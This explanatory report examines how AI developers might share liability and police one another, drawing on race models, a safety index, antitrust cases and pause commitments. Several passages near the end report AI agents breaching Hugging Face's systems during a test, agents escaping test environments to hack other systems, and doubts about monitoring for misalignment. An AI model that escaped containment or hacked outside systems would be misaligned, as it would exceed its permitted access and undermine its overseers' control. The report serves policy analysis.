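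Having several monitors also protects against honest mistakes. Trout describes what the philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning actors can each take a harmful step alone, the most mistaken of them decides the outcome. If five developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous technology safe to release, the chance that at least one releases it is 23%. If one dominant developer could veto the others but nobody could veto it, the chance would fall to 5%. If a release needed approval from a majority of the five, the chance would fall to about 0.1%.

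The last figure assumes that the developers make mistakes independently, but they use similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers, so they could all overlook the same danger. Even so, a group with one dominant monitor would rely on that developer's judgement about its own products. Trout thinks a mutual insurer, whose members elect its board, is the closest practical equivalent to letting competitors vote on one another's behaviour.

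A dominant developer would be most useful in making safety tools, because the developer with the best researchers could supply them to the whole group. Inspection is harder to leave to a single member, because somebody has to inspect that member too.

### What developers do already

Developers do a little monitoring of one another without shared liability. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

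This looks more like an exchange between near-equals than a large member doing the monitoring for small ones. Each developer paid for its own tests and received a free review in return. The monitoring was also mild, because the models were already on sale and neither company gained any power to delay the other's next release.

The industry also has a common body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its members fund it and have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their systems. The founders and several philanthropists set up a safety research fund with just over $10 million. At its November 2026 rate, Anthropic alone takes in that much in just over an hour. xAI was not among the six members, so the forum began without one of the developers a liability group would most need.

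Trout thinks the forum could develop into something like the nuclear industry's institute, but that it has a very long way to go. Unlike the institute, the forum has no right to inspect and grade its members.

Anthropic brought outside evaluators into the company in October 2026, and OpenAI did the same in November. These evaluators can see a developer's work more closely than a rival is ever likely to. But each developer arranges its own monitoring, so the other developers have neither paid for it nor gained a right to act on the findings.

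The White House Accord on Super Intelligence follows the same approach. President Trump published it on 29 September 2026, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary.

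According to Basu, Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and the one-page document does have each company promise to check itself. Basu's account mentions no requirement to inspect a rival or pay for a rival's accident. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the document but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

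The US government has done the most forceful monitoring so far. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the government used export controls to effectively take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market, then worked with the company to improve the models' security before they became available again. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let a Commerce Department centre assess early versions of their models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

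A capable public inspector gives rivals less reason to watch one another, as state regulators probably do in insurance. But the administration has declined to publish the framework it uses to evaluate models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that rules for such an important technology should not be secret and voluntary. Secrecy would also leave a liability group's members unable to tell which dangers the government was checking for and which it had left to them.

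### Letting a rival in

Monitoring one developer would cost $45 million a year, about five hours of Anthropic's revenue, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A monitor also needs access, and AI developers have more to fear from letting a competitor in than nuclear operators did. Many electric utilities served separate areas, so an engineer on loan from one company could learn how another's plant worked without helping their employer take its customers.

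Much of an AI developer's value lies in its methods and in what its staff know. Trout notes that California, where much of the industry works, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. An engineer who spent a month inspecting a rival could bring its best ideas back to their own employer without copying any files. Developers therefore have a self-interested reason to offer to inspect their rivals, and an equally good reason to refuse inspection by them.

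The OpenAI and Anthropic tests avoided most of this difficulty because each company used publicly available models. But a company can still withdraw that access from a competitor. In August 2025, around the time of the tests, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to its models for breaking Anthropic's terms of use. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

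Testing a finished model also reveals little about how its developer makes decisions. According to Basu's summary, *The New York Times* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A rival that tested only OpenAI's public models would not have seen those warnings. An inspector with access to staff and internal messages might have seen them, but few companies would give a competitor that access.

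A neutral body could keep each developer's secrets from the others. But it would need people who understand the technology, and most of them work for the developers. Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators do with their institute. This would bring back some of the risk to trade secrets. Trout and colleagues add that the government can assess some dangers, such as AI help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, better than any private evaluator.

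Antitrust law is another obstacle because it limits agreements between competitors, and an agreement to delay a dangerous model could look much like an agreement to reduce competition. US courts judge many agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would pass this test, but favors writing an exemption into the law to remove any doubt.

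Even if an exemption settled the legal question, a leading developer could still have a commercial motive to object to a rival's model. Suppose the leader would owe $30 billion if the rival caused a disaster, and delaying the rival's model cut the chance of that disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The delay would save the leader $30 million in expected payments. If it also kept $1 billion of profitable business from moving to the rival, the leader would have a much larger reason to find the model unsafe. Regulators and the rival would have trouble telling whether the leader's objection was sincere.

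Finally, AI companies change much faster than the firms other inspectors examine. The nuclear institute visits a plant about every two years, and the German banks' auditors took eleven months to examine Greensill. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion to $81 billion over a similar period. By the time an inspector that slow reported, the company would have released new models to far more customers.

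Inspectors could instead check each important model before its release, as the Commerce Department's centre does. That helps only if the developer waits for the results. Trout cites press reports from 2024 and 2025 of leading developers rushing their safety tests, or finishing them after a model was on sale. A developer may also use a new model internally before releasing it, so a check just before release could come too late. Evaluators who work permanently inside a company can more easily keep up with its new models, and a developer is more likely to let them in than a team from its closest competitor.

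## Do trailing developers take more risk than leaders, and would that break mutual policing?

The examples so far have assumed that monitoring cuts every firm's chance of disaster by the same amount. But developers may differ a lot in how much risk they will take. People usually worry about the laggard, a firm that has fallen behind in a technological race and is trying to catch the leader. If laggards take more risk, the members with the most to lose would have to police those with the least to lose.

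### A gamble at the others' expense

Suppose several developers are racing for a prize worth 100. A trailing developer with assets of 10 has a 10% chance of winning. It can raise that to 20% by cutting corners on safety, but this brings a 2% chance of an accident that causes a loss of 1,000.

The gamble adds 10 to the laggard's expected winnings. The laggard can lose only the 10 it owns in an accident, so its expected loss is 0.2. The other members of its mutual liability group can expect to pay the remaining 19.8.

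Suppose a leader has assets of 500 and is already likely to win, so the same gamble would add only 5 to its expected winnings. The risk of losing all 500 in an accident is an expected loss of 10, so the leader declines the gamble.

The peers would save 19.8 by stopping the laggard and nothing by watching the leader, which behaves well anyway. But the laggard would lose 9.8 if stopped, so the member most worth policing will also resist the most.

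Fines don't solve this unless the others are certain to catch the laggard. If it behaves, it has assets of 10 and a chance at the prize that is worth 10, for a total of 20. If it gambles, its chance at the prize is worth 20, so it has 30 if it isn't caught and still has 20 if the others fine it everything it owns. If they could also expel it from the race, getting caught would leave it with nothing, and they would need to catch it only about a third of the time to deter it.

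The peers could also pay the trailing developer not to gamble. Any payment between 9.8 and 19.8 would leave both sides better off. A peer would pay alone only if it bore at least 49.5% of the unpaid loss, so the peers would otherwise have to agree on who pays. Payments would also tempt other developers to threaten gambles they did not intend to take.

Like the 5% firm with only $2 billion, the laggard would also have little reason to monitor the others, since it can lose only 10.

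These results assume that the leader has little to gain and that both firms' systems are equally dangerous. The table shows the effect of changing each assumption while keeping the chance of an accident at 2%.

| Developer | Size of accident | Gain from gambling | Its own expected loss | Peers' expected bill if it gambles | Does it gamble? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard | 1,000 | 10 | 0.2 | 19.8 | Yes |
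| Laggard with a weaker system | 100 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Leader | 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 10 | No |
| Leader with a stronger system | 10,000 | 5 | 10 | 190 | No |
| The same leader with a rival close behind | 10,000 | 15 | 10 | 190 | Yes |

The leader in the last row is less inclined to gamble than either laggard, but its peers have far more to gain by stopping it. How much a developer needs policing therefore depends on how little it has to lose, what its systems can do, and how close its rivals are.

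### Why a laggard prefers long shots

Economists have studied the laggard's incentives in models where firms choose how much risk to take in research. Suppose one round of a race remains and the leader is one step ahead. Both firms advance equally on average, but each can choose a risky research method whose results vary around that average with a standard deviation of one step. If both play safe, the laggard is sure to lose. If only the laggard takes the risk, it wins 16% of the time, assuming a normal distribution. If both take it, the laggard wins 24% of the time, so the leader plays safe.

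Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when Firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the trailing firm takes more risk than the leader in a race with no fixed end. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* finds that in a two-stage race, the follower is more likely to choose a risky path and the leader invests more. Cabral and Anderson, in *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance*, find that patient players take risks when far enough behind and play safe when far enough ahead, but they also give a condition under which both take risks when neither has much of a lead.

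Fund managers seem to offer a real example. In 1996 Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks found that, among 334 American growth funds, those trailing at mid-year increased the volatility of their portfolios more than those in front. That evidence is now weaker, because the effect disappeared when Jeffrey Busse repeated the test with daily returns in 2001.

Taking long shots in research is also different from risking accidents. A laggard that bets on an unusual way of training AI models may waste its own money without endangering anybody. In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000), the laggard chooses a less promising path than the leader's simply because it is different. That could even help a mutual liability group, since firms that use different methods are less likely to share a flaw and fail together. The economic models support the worry about laggards only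 where the quick way to catch up is also the dangerous one.

### Why a leader might hurry

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of a race in which speed itself is dangerous. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

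Suppose there are *n* teams and each knows only its own capability. A team with capability *x* then chooses a safety level of

*x* / (*en* − *e* + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and an enmity of 1, this is half the team's capability. A team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25, while one with 1.5 chooses 0.75. The weaker team is far more reckless, as the worry about laggards implies. But it still loses, with a score of 0.25 against 0.75, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The public therefore faces a 25% risk from the stronger team and none from the weaker one.

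If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, again up to 1, where Δ is the size of its lead. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is a full point ahead takes no risk. A leader that is 0.3 points ahead accepts a 70% chance of disaster, because if it took less risk, the second team could overtake it by abandoning safety.

More information generally makes this race more dangerous, although public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and risk-taking matters more than skill. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. Peer monitoring could therefore make the race more dangerous, because it would tell developers how close their rivals are.

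Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that hidden progress is the greater danger. In their model, two firms can speed up or slow down at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of what is safe, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The longer a firm can hide its latest systems, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

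The two models differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot react to one another, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival by racing. AI developers release models every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems closer to their situation. Inspectors could also report on a rival's safeguards without revealing how good its next model is, which could limit the damage that Armstrong and his colleagues describe.

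In Fudenberg and Koh's "pacing equilibrium", the firm behind always races at full speed, while the leader may stop and wait for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up. The follower's speed causes no immediate danger, because the risk comes only from the more advanced firm. But it does erode the leader's advantage, and if safety knowledge is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing.

Whether firms restrain themselves depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own progress and fall at a rate β with its rival's, and a firm that paces itself for safety advances at a fraction *g* of full speed. If the effective rate of disaster from racing is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium of the kind studied. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. Between these limits, either can happen. With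 α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

In one example with a disaster rate of 0.9, a leader starts slightly ahead of a laggard. The leader waits if it expects the laggard to slow down after catching up. If it expects the laggard to keep racing, it races too, because racing is worth 0.3448 and waiting 0.3396, a difference of only about 1.5%. A mutual liability group that could guarantee that the laggard would slow down after catching up would therefore change the leader's behaviour as well.

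*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that if coming second is bad enough, players will race however large the shared catastrophe might be, because a developer has no reason to hold back if its rival will cause the same disaster anyway. Fudenberg and Koh's leader can hold back because doing so reduces the risk. The disagreement is largely about whether one firm's restraint makes the world safer or merely lets someone else go first. Making firms pay for one another's disasters does not ensure that restraint makes the world safer unless they can also slow one another down.

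### How different are the incentives?

The figures in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) allow a rough comparison between leaders and laggards. In its model, a catastrophe destroys every developer's stake, and arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time.

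With Gan's figures, that leader would accept a 2.3% cut in everybody's chance of avoiding catastrophe if it could arrive one month sooner, and each laggard would accept a 2.6% cut. The leader has more to lose, but an extra month also adds more to its chance of winning, and these effects nearly cancel out. So when both would lose everything, the laggard is only slightly more reckless than the leader. The first example gave a much larger difference because it assumed one firm had 50 times as much to lose as the other.

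In Gan's main scenario, three equal developers race through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint value, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. The 75% figure is an assumption taken from a scenario, so the comparisons matter more than the absolute numbers.

If each developer had to count all the harm its research might do to the others, but still competed for the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 33%. If speed no longer affected who won, but each developer still ignored the harm to the others, it would fall to 12%. Liability mainly addresses developers' disregard for harm to one another. Even if a group eliminated that disregard, much of the danger would remain because its members would still want to win.

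Policing safety work without limiting speed also reduces risk less than one might expect, because developers use some of the extra safety to go faster. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every developer spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the share they spend on making models more capable rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%.

### Falling behind in the laboratory

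In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half. Unsafe choices also gave a higher immediate payoff, but they raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

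Players who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. The researchers found this when they looked for other patterns after their two predictions had failed. They had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a separate test of attitudes to risk would predict who chose Unsafe.

This is weak evidence that laggards take more risk. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of a player's lead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. The result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first choice. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and their opponent had chosen Safe, the estimates imply that a bigger lead slightly raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe again. On average, winners chose Unsafe more often than losers,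 presumably because that was how they got ahead.

A rival's behaviour had a clearer effect. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same rose by about 80%. One reckless firm may make its competitors more reckless too. In the first example, the peers' bill of 19.8 would then understate the laggard's cost to the group, because the laggard's risk-taking could prompt the leader to take risks as well.

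The players risked only their own winnings, though, and neither had to pay for the other's setback. They could not inspect each other, and could punish each other only by playing Unsafe themselves. The experiment shows a problem mutual policing would have to overcome, but doesn't test whether it would work.

### Are the leading AI developers more careful?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine AI companies. Seven experts graded each company on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The table gives each company's overall score, where 4.0 is an A, and its grades in two of the six areas.

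| Developer | Overall | Current harms | Information sharing | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B− | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | B− | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D− | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | C− | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | C− | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | D− | D− | No |
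| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | D− | No |

The three developers with the strongest models ranked highest on the index, as one would expect if trailing developers were more reckless. But a developer's score depends on its appetite for risk, how dangerous its systems are and how much it tells outsiders, and the theory is only about the first of these.

Disclosure probably explains part of the ranking. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. The grades for current harms rely less on what a company chooses to publish, because they include results from standard safety tests. On those grades, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta, and not much worse than OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A company can also be careful without publishing a policy, or ignore a good policy that it has published.

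Being behind doesn't always lead to worse safety either. Meta's grade rose from D to D+ in the six months before the index came out, while OpenAI's fell from C+ to C. The leaders' grades weren't good, and none of the nine companies scored higher than D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

A developer's sacrifices for safety are better evidence of its appetite for risk. Moonshot, a Chinese company that trails the American leaders, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to The Next Web, this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot gave up some performance to limit misuse, which a trailing developer with nothing to lose would not do. Even so, the new model scored far above its predecessor's 33%. In November, Moonshot took the risk of publishing the new model's weights, the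 numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can now download the model and Moonshot can't take it back.

OpenAI made a larger sacrifice in August 2026, but only after trouble with its own models. They had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both as signs of growing risk. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company paused some of its most advanced training. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that its new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%.

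This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's leader, which races some distance beyond what is safe and then stops. It also shows why a leader may be the more dangerous firm even if it is more cautious. A developer with weaker models could not have reached that level of hacking ability, however reckless it was. The pause was temporary, and by November a later version of Astra was among the strongest models on public sale.

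Anthropic has also disclosed that its AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported in December 2026. These disclosures make the two leaders look worse than companies that have reported nothing. Some of those companies may have had no escapes because their agents are less capable or better contained. Others may have failed to notice an escape or kept quiet about it. A group that punished every incident its members reported would reward those that kept quiet.

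METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, raised a similar difficulty in October 2026 after reviewing Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). METR thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It also suspected, from examples withheld from the public, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked. If METR is right, the company with the best grade in the index is relatively safe for a reason that will disappear as its models improve.

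The evidence from AI companies is too mixed to show that laggards are more willing to take risks. It covers only nine companies, which differ in country, wealth and product as well as in their place in the race. There is stronger evidence that weaker companies disclose less. This would matter to a mutual liability group even if those companies were just as careful as the leaders, because members would have to spend more to find that out.

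### Promises that depend on rivals

The leading developers have made some of their caution conditional on what others do. Anthropic's first safety policy promised a pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

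Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its commitments for highly capable models now depend on which of these situations the company is in:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay its work for as long as it needs to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
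- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay its own work until it can.

Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in such cases, but it doesn't promise one. Such a race matches the dangerous case in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a leader with a small lead takes the most risk.

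OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective.

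The Future of Life Institute counts Google DeepMind and Meta, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, among the companies that have weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The criticism is fair if promises are meant to hold even when keeping them becomes difficult. But Gan's model suggests why they are hard to keep. When one developer slows to the pace that would be best for all, its rivals slow only part of the way, and each developer would gain by speeding up again.

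Mutual policing could also supply the evidence that conditional promises depend on. Anthropic's second commitment applies only if it has strong evidence about all its relevant competitors, and it currently has little way to get that evidence. If an inspector could show every member that the others had good safeguards, the commitment would take effect. But if the inspector found a careless laggard and nobody could make the laggard improve, inspection could have the opposite effect, because leaders would then have proof that a rival was not holding back.

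### Rivals outside the group

A mutual liability group cannot include every developer. An American law could reach Meta and xAI, but it would have less power over companies in China, or over Mistral in France unless Mistral did business in the United States. The best models with downloadable weights are Chinese, and they are some months behind the leaders.

A lead of that size gives the members some time. Suppose they are six months ahead of the best outsider, safety knowledge advances half as fast as AI capabilities can, and the members are two months of progress past what is safe. If they pause, safety knowledge catches up after four months, before the outsider does. If they are four months of progress past what is safe, safety knowledge needs eight months to catch up, but the outsider needs only six. From then on, the outsider decides how much risk everybody faces. Members that slow down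 early therefore give up less of their lead than members that wait.

Outsiders can also make a policy that is sensible for the group bad for the public. Suppose restraint cuts the members' combined chance of causing a disaster this year from 1% to 0.5%, but an outsider takes their customers and hurries to exploit its new position. If the outsider's chance of causing a disaster rises from 0.5% to 1.2%, the total rises from 1.5% to 1.7%. The members still save money because they don't pay for the outsider's accidents. Restraint would be against their interests only if the outsider's disaster would also hurt them in other ways, such as by leading governments to shut down the whole industry.

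Gan leaves foreign rivals out of the model, but two of its results suggest how outsiders might affect the members. If an outsider counts as a fourth developer in a race between three, the chance of catastrophe rises from 75% to 81%. If cheap models from outsiders instead make arriving first half as decisive, the chance falls to 49%, because developers gain less from speed. A company that publishes its model weights probably has both effects to some degree.

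Gan also finds that developers would slow to the jointly best pace if all of them published their research findings at once, because nobody could get ahead and each developer's work would move everyone forward. Publishing weights is a much weaker step. It lets others use a finished model, but the company can keep its training methods private and start on the next model before releasing the last.

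The leaders appear to take outsiders seriously. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause, but none of the companies has promised to go first. The Future of Life Institute notes that all these offers depend on well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms they could check.

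Outsiders also weaken the one punishment that worked on the laggard in the first example. Expelling the laggard would spare its peers the expected bill of 19.8 but leave the victims to bear the loss. Expulsion would stop the gamble only if the laggard also lost something it needed to keep competing, such as computing power, customers or permission to operate. A laggard that could get these abroad would become another outsider, with no peers to watch it.

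## Which rules would divide the burden without giving large members control?

A group that can expel a reckless developer can also expel a careful one for undercutting the other members' prices. If large members pay for most of the monitoring, they may also choose the monitor, write its standards and use both against smaller competitors. A rule for sharing the burden therefore has to be judged by both who bears the cost and who gains power over the others.

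### Raising rivals' costs

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued that a large firm can profit from something that increases its own costs if it hurts competitors more.

Suppose a leading AI developer competes with four small ones that each make a profit of $30 million a year. A new rule requires every developer to buy an annual inspection for $45 million. The small developers would each lose $15 million a year, so they close. If the leader earns an extra $100 million a year from their former customers, it ends up $55 million a year better off, even if the inspections never prevent an accident.

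A large developer can gain this way even if the small ones stay in business. In Salop and Scheffman's model, the large firm gains if its competitors' burden lets it raise its price by more than its own average cost has risen, without losing sales. A leader with 100 million subscribers pays 45 cents per subscriber for its inspection. If its competitors' burden lets it charge each subscriber $1 more, it again gains $55 million. Salop and Scheffman thought this strategy more attractive than cutting prices to ruin a competitor, because a firm that cuts its prices loses money immediately and may not recover it later.

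Funding the inspections with a levy on revenue removes most of this motive. Suppose the same five inspections cost $225 million in all and the leader has 92% of the revenue. The leader pays $207 million and each small developer pays $4.5 million. The small developers stay in business, so the leader can't pick up their customers and has little reason to support the inspections unless it expects them to prevent losses.

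The US Supreme Court considered a similar accusation in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). A small coal company alleged that the miners' union and the large mines had agreed on wages that small mines could not afford. Large mines used more machinery, so higher wages hurt them less. The court held that such an agreement could break antitrust law, but that companies may lobby the government together even if they hope to destroy their competitors. Leading AI developers can therefore legally ask Congress to require inspections that would ruin small ones, but they take a legal risk if they impose the same inspections themselves.

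### What antitrust law allows

Competitors may write and enforce safety standards together. When US courts apply the rule of reason to a standard, they look closely at who controlled the process.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a vice president of the leading maker of a boiler safety device sat on the committee that interpreted the society's safety code. After a small competitor, Hydrolevel, won an important customer, the vice president and the committee's chairman helped write a letter asking the society about devices like Hydrolevel's. The chairman then wrote the society's answer, which the leading firm's salesmen used to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device violated the code. The Supreme Court held the society liable.

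*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote on whether an electrical safety code should allow plastic pipes for wiring. Steel-pipe makers, including the country's largest, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The court refused to treat their campaign as protected lobbying, although many states routinely adopted the code as law.

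Neither case prevents honest inspection. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a bigger obstacle to an agreement among AI developers to slow down. The engineers had banned competitive bidding because they thought low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. A common testing standard might well survive an antitrust challenge, but a pact to delay new models because racing is dangerous looks much more like the engineers' ban.

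Even sharing technical information can be risky. Ball (2025) concludes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers need a third party to handle it, either the government or a private body the government has authorised.

### "Regulatory capture"

The dispute over Dario Amodei's proposals involves the same worry about large firms. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for legislation. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, developers would have to assess the risks of models they use only internally, as well as those they sell. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test frontier models and could block a training run. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, much as examiners work inside banks. An agency would hold back models whose safeguards were too weak for their abilities. Developers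 would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his objection that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. In October, Sacks had attacked an earlier bill, drafted by Anthropic, for covering any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. That is about a hundredth of what the leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. But he also wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026),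 so much of his complaint is about where to set the threshold.

Parts of Amodei's plan fit Salop and Scheffman's model better than others. Six resident evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $3 million a year. Anthropic takes in that much in about 20 minutes, but it is 15% of the revenue of a start-up with $20 million in sales. The waiting period probably works the other way. If it applies only to models at the frontier, it holds back the leader while others catch up. (Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days.)

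VandeHei and Allen answer Sacks by noting that small models carry risks too, especially those that users can download and modify. Those risks are a good reason to inspect some small developers, but not to charge them as much as Google.

Other critics think the leaders have asked for too little. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. Amodei writes that the company's strategy of drawing others towards better practices works best when it is in the lead. Safety advocates objected that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why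 Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reports that the company's head of federal affairs said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted.

Sacks thought the bill was too hard on small companies, and the safety advocates thought it was too easy on large ones. Both could be right, because a leading company would gain most from rules that burden its competitors heavily and require little of the company itself.

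Sacks would rely on product liability and market pressure. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the developers to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls the request "a ruse". But product liability cannot deter a developer from causing damage it could never pay for.

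Amodei wants both regulation and liability, with responsibility "apportioned based on fault". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports this passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Apportioning responsibility by fault would rule out residual liability, which makes members pay for accidents they did not cause. So neither Amodei nor Sacks is proposing a mutual liability group, although their argument about fixed costs and thresholds would apply to one.

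### Eight rules and two tests

| Rule | Who bears the cost | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| Shares weighted by risk | Members with dangerous or poorly documented systems | Whoever scores the risk |
| Charges paid in advance | All members, including one that later fails | Whoever runs the fund and sets the joining fee |
| Collateral from members with few assets | Poor members | Rich members and lenders |
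| Levy for a common inspector | Mostly large members | The inspector, and any member able to withhold its money |
| Reimbursement or better terms for one monitor | The other members | The monitor |
| Cap on any one member's share | Smaller members, or the public | Smaller members, if votes follow payment |
| Voting separate from payment | No change | Small members |
| Exemption for small firms | Large members, and victims of exempt firms | Whoever sets the threshold |

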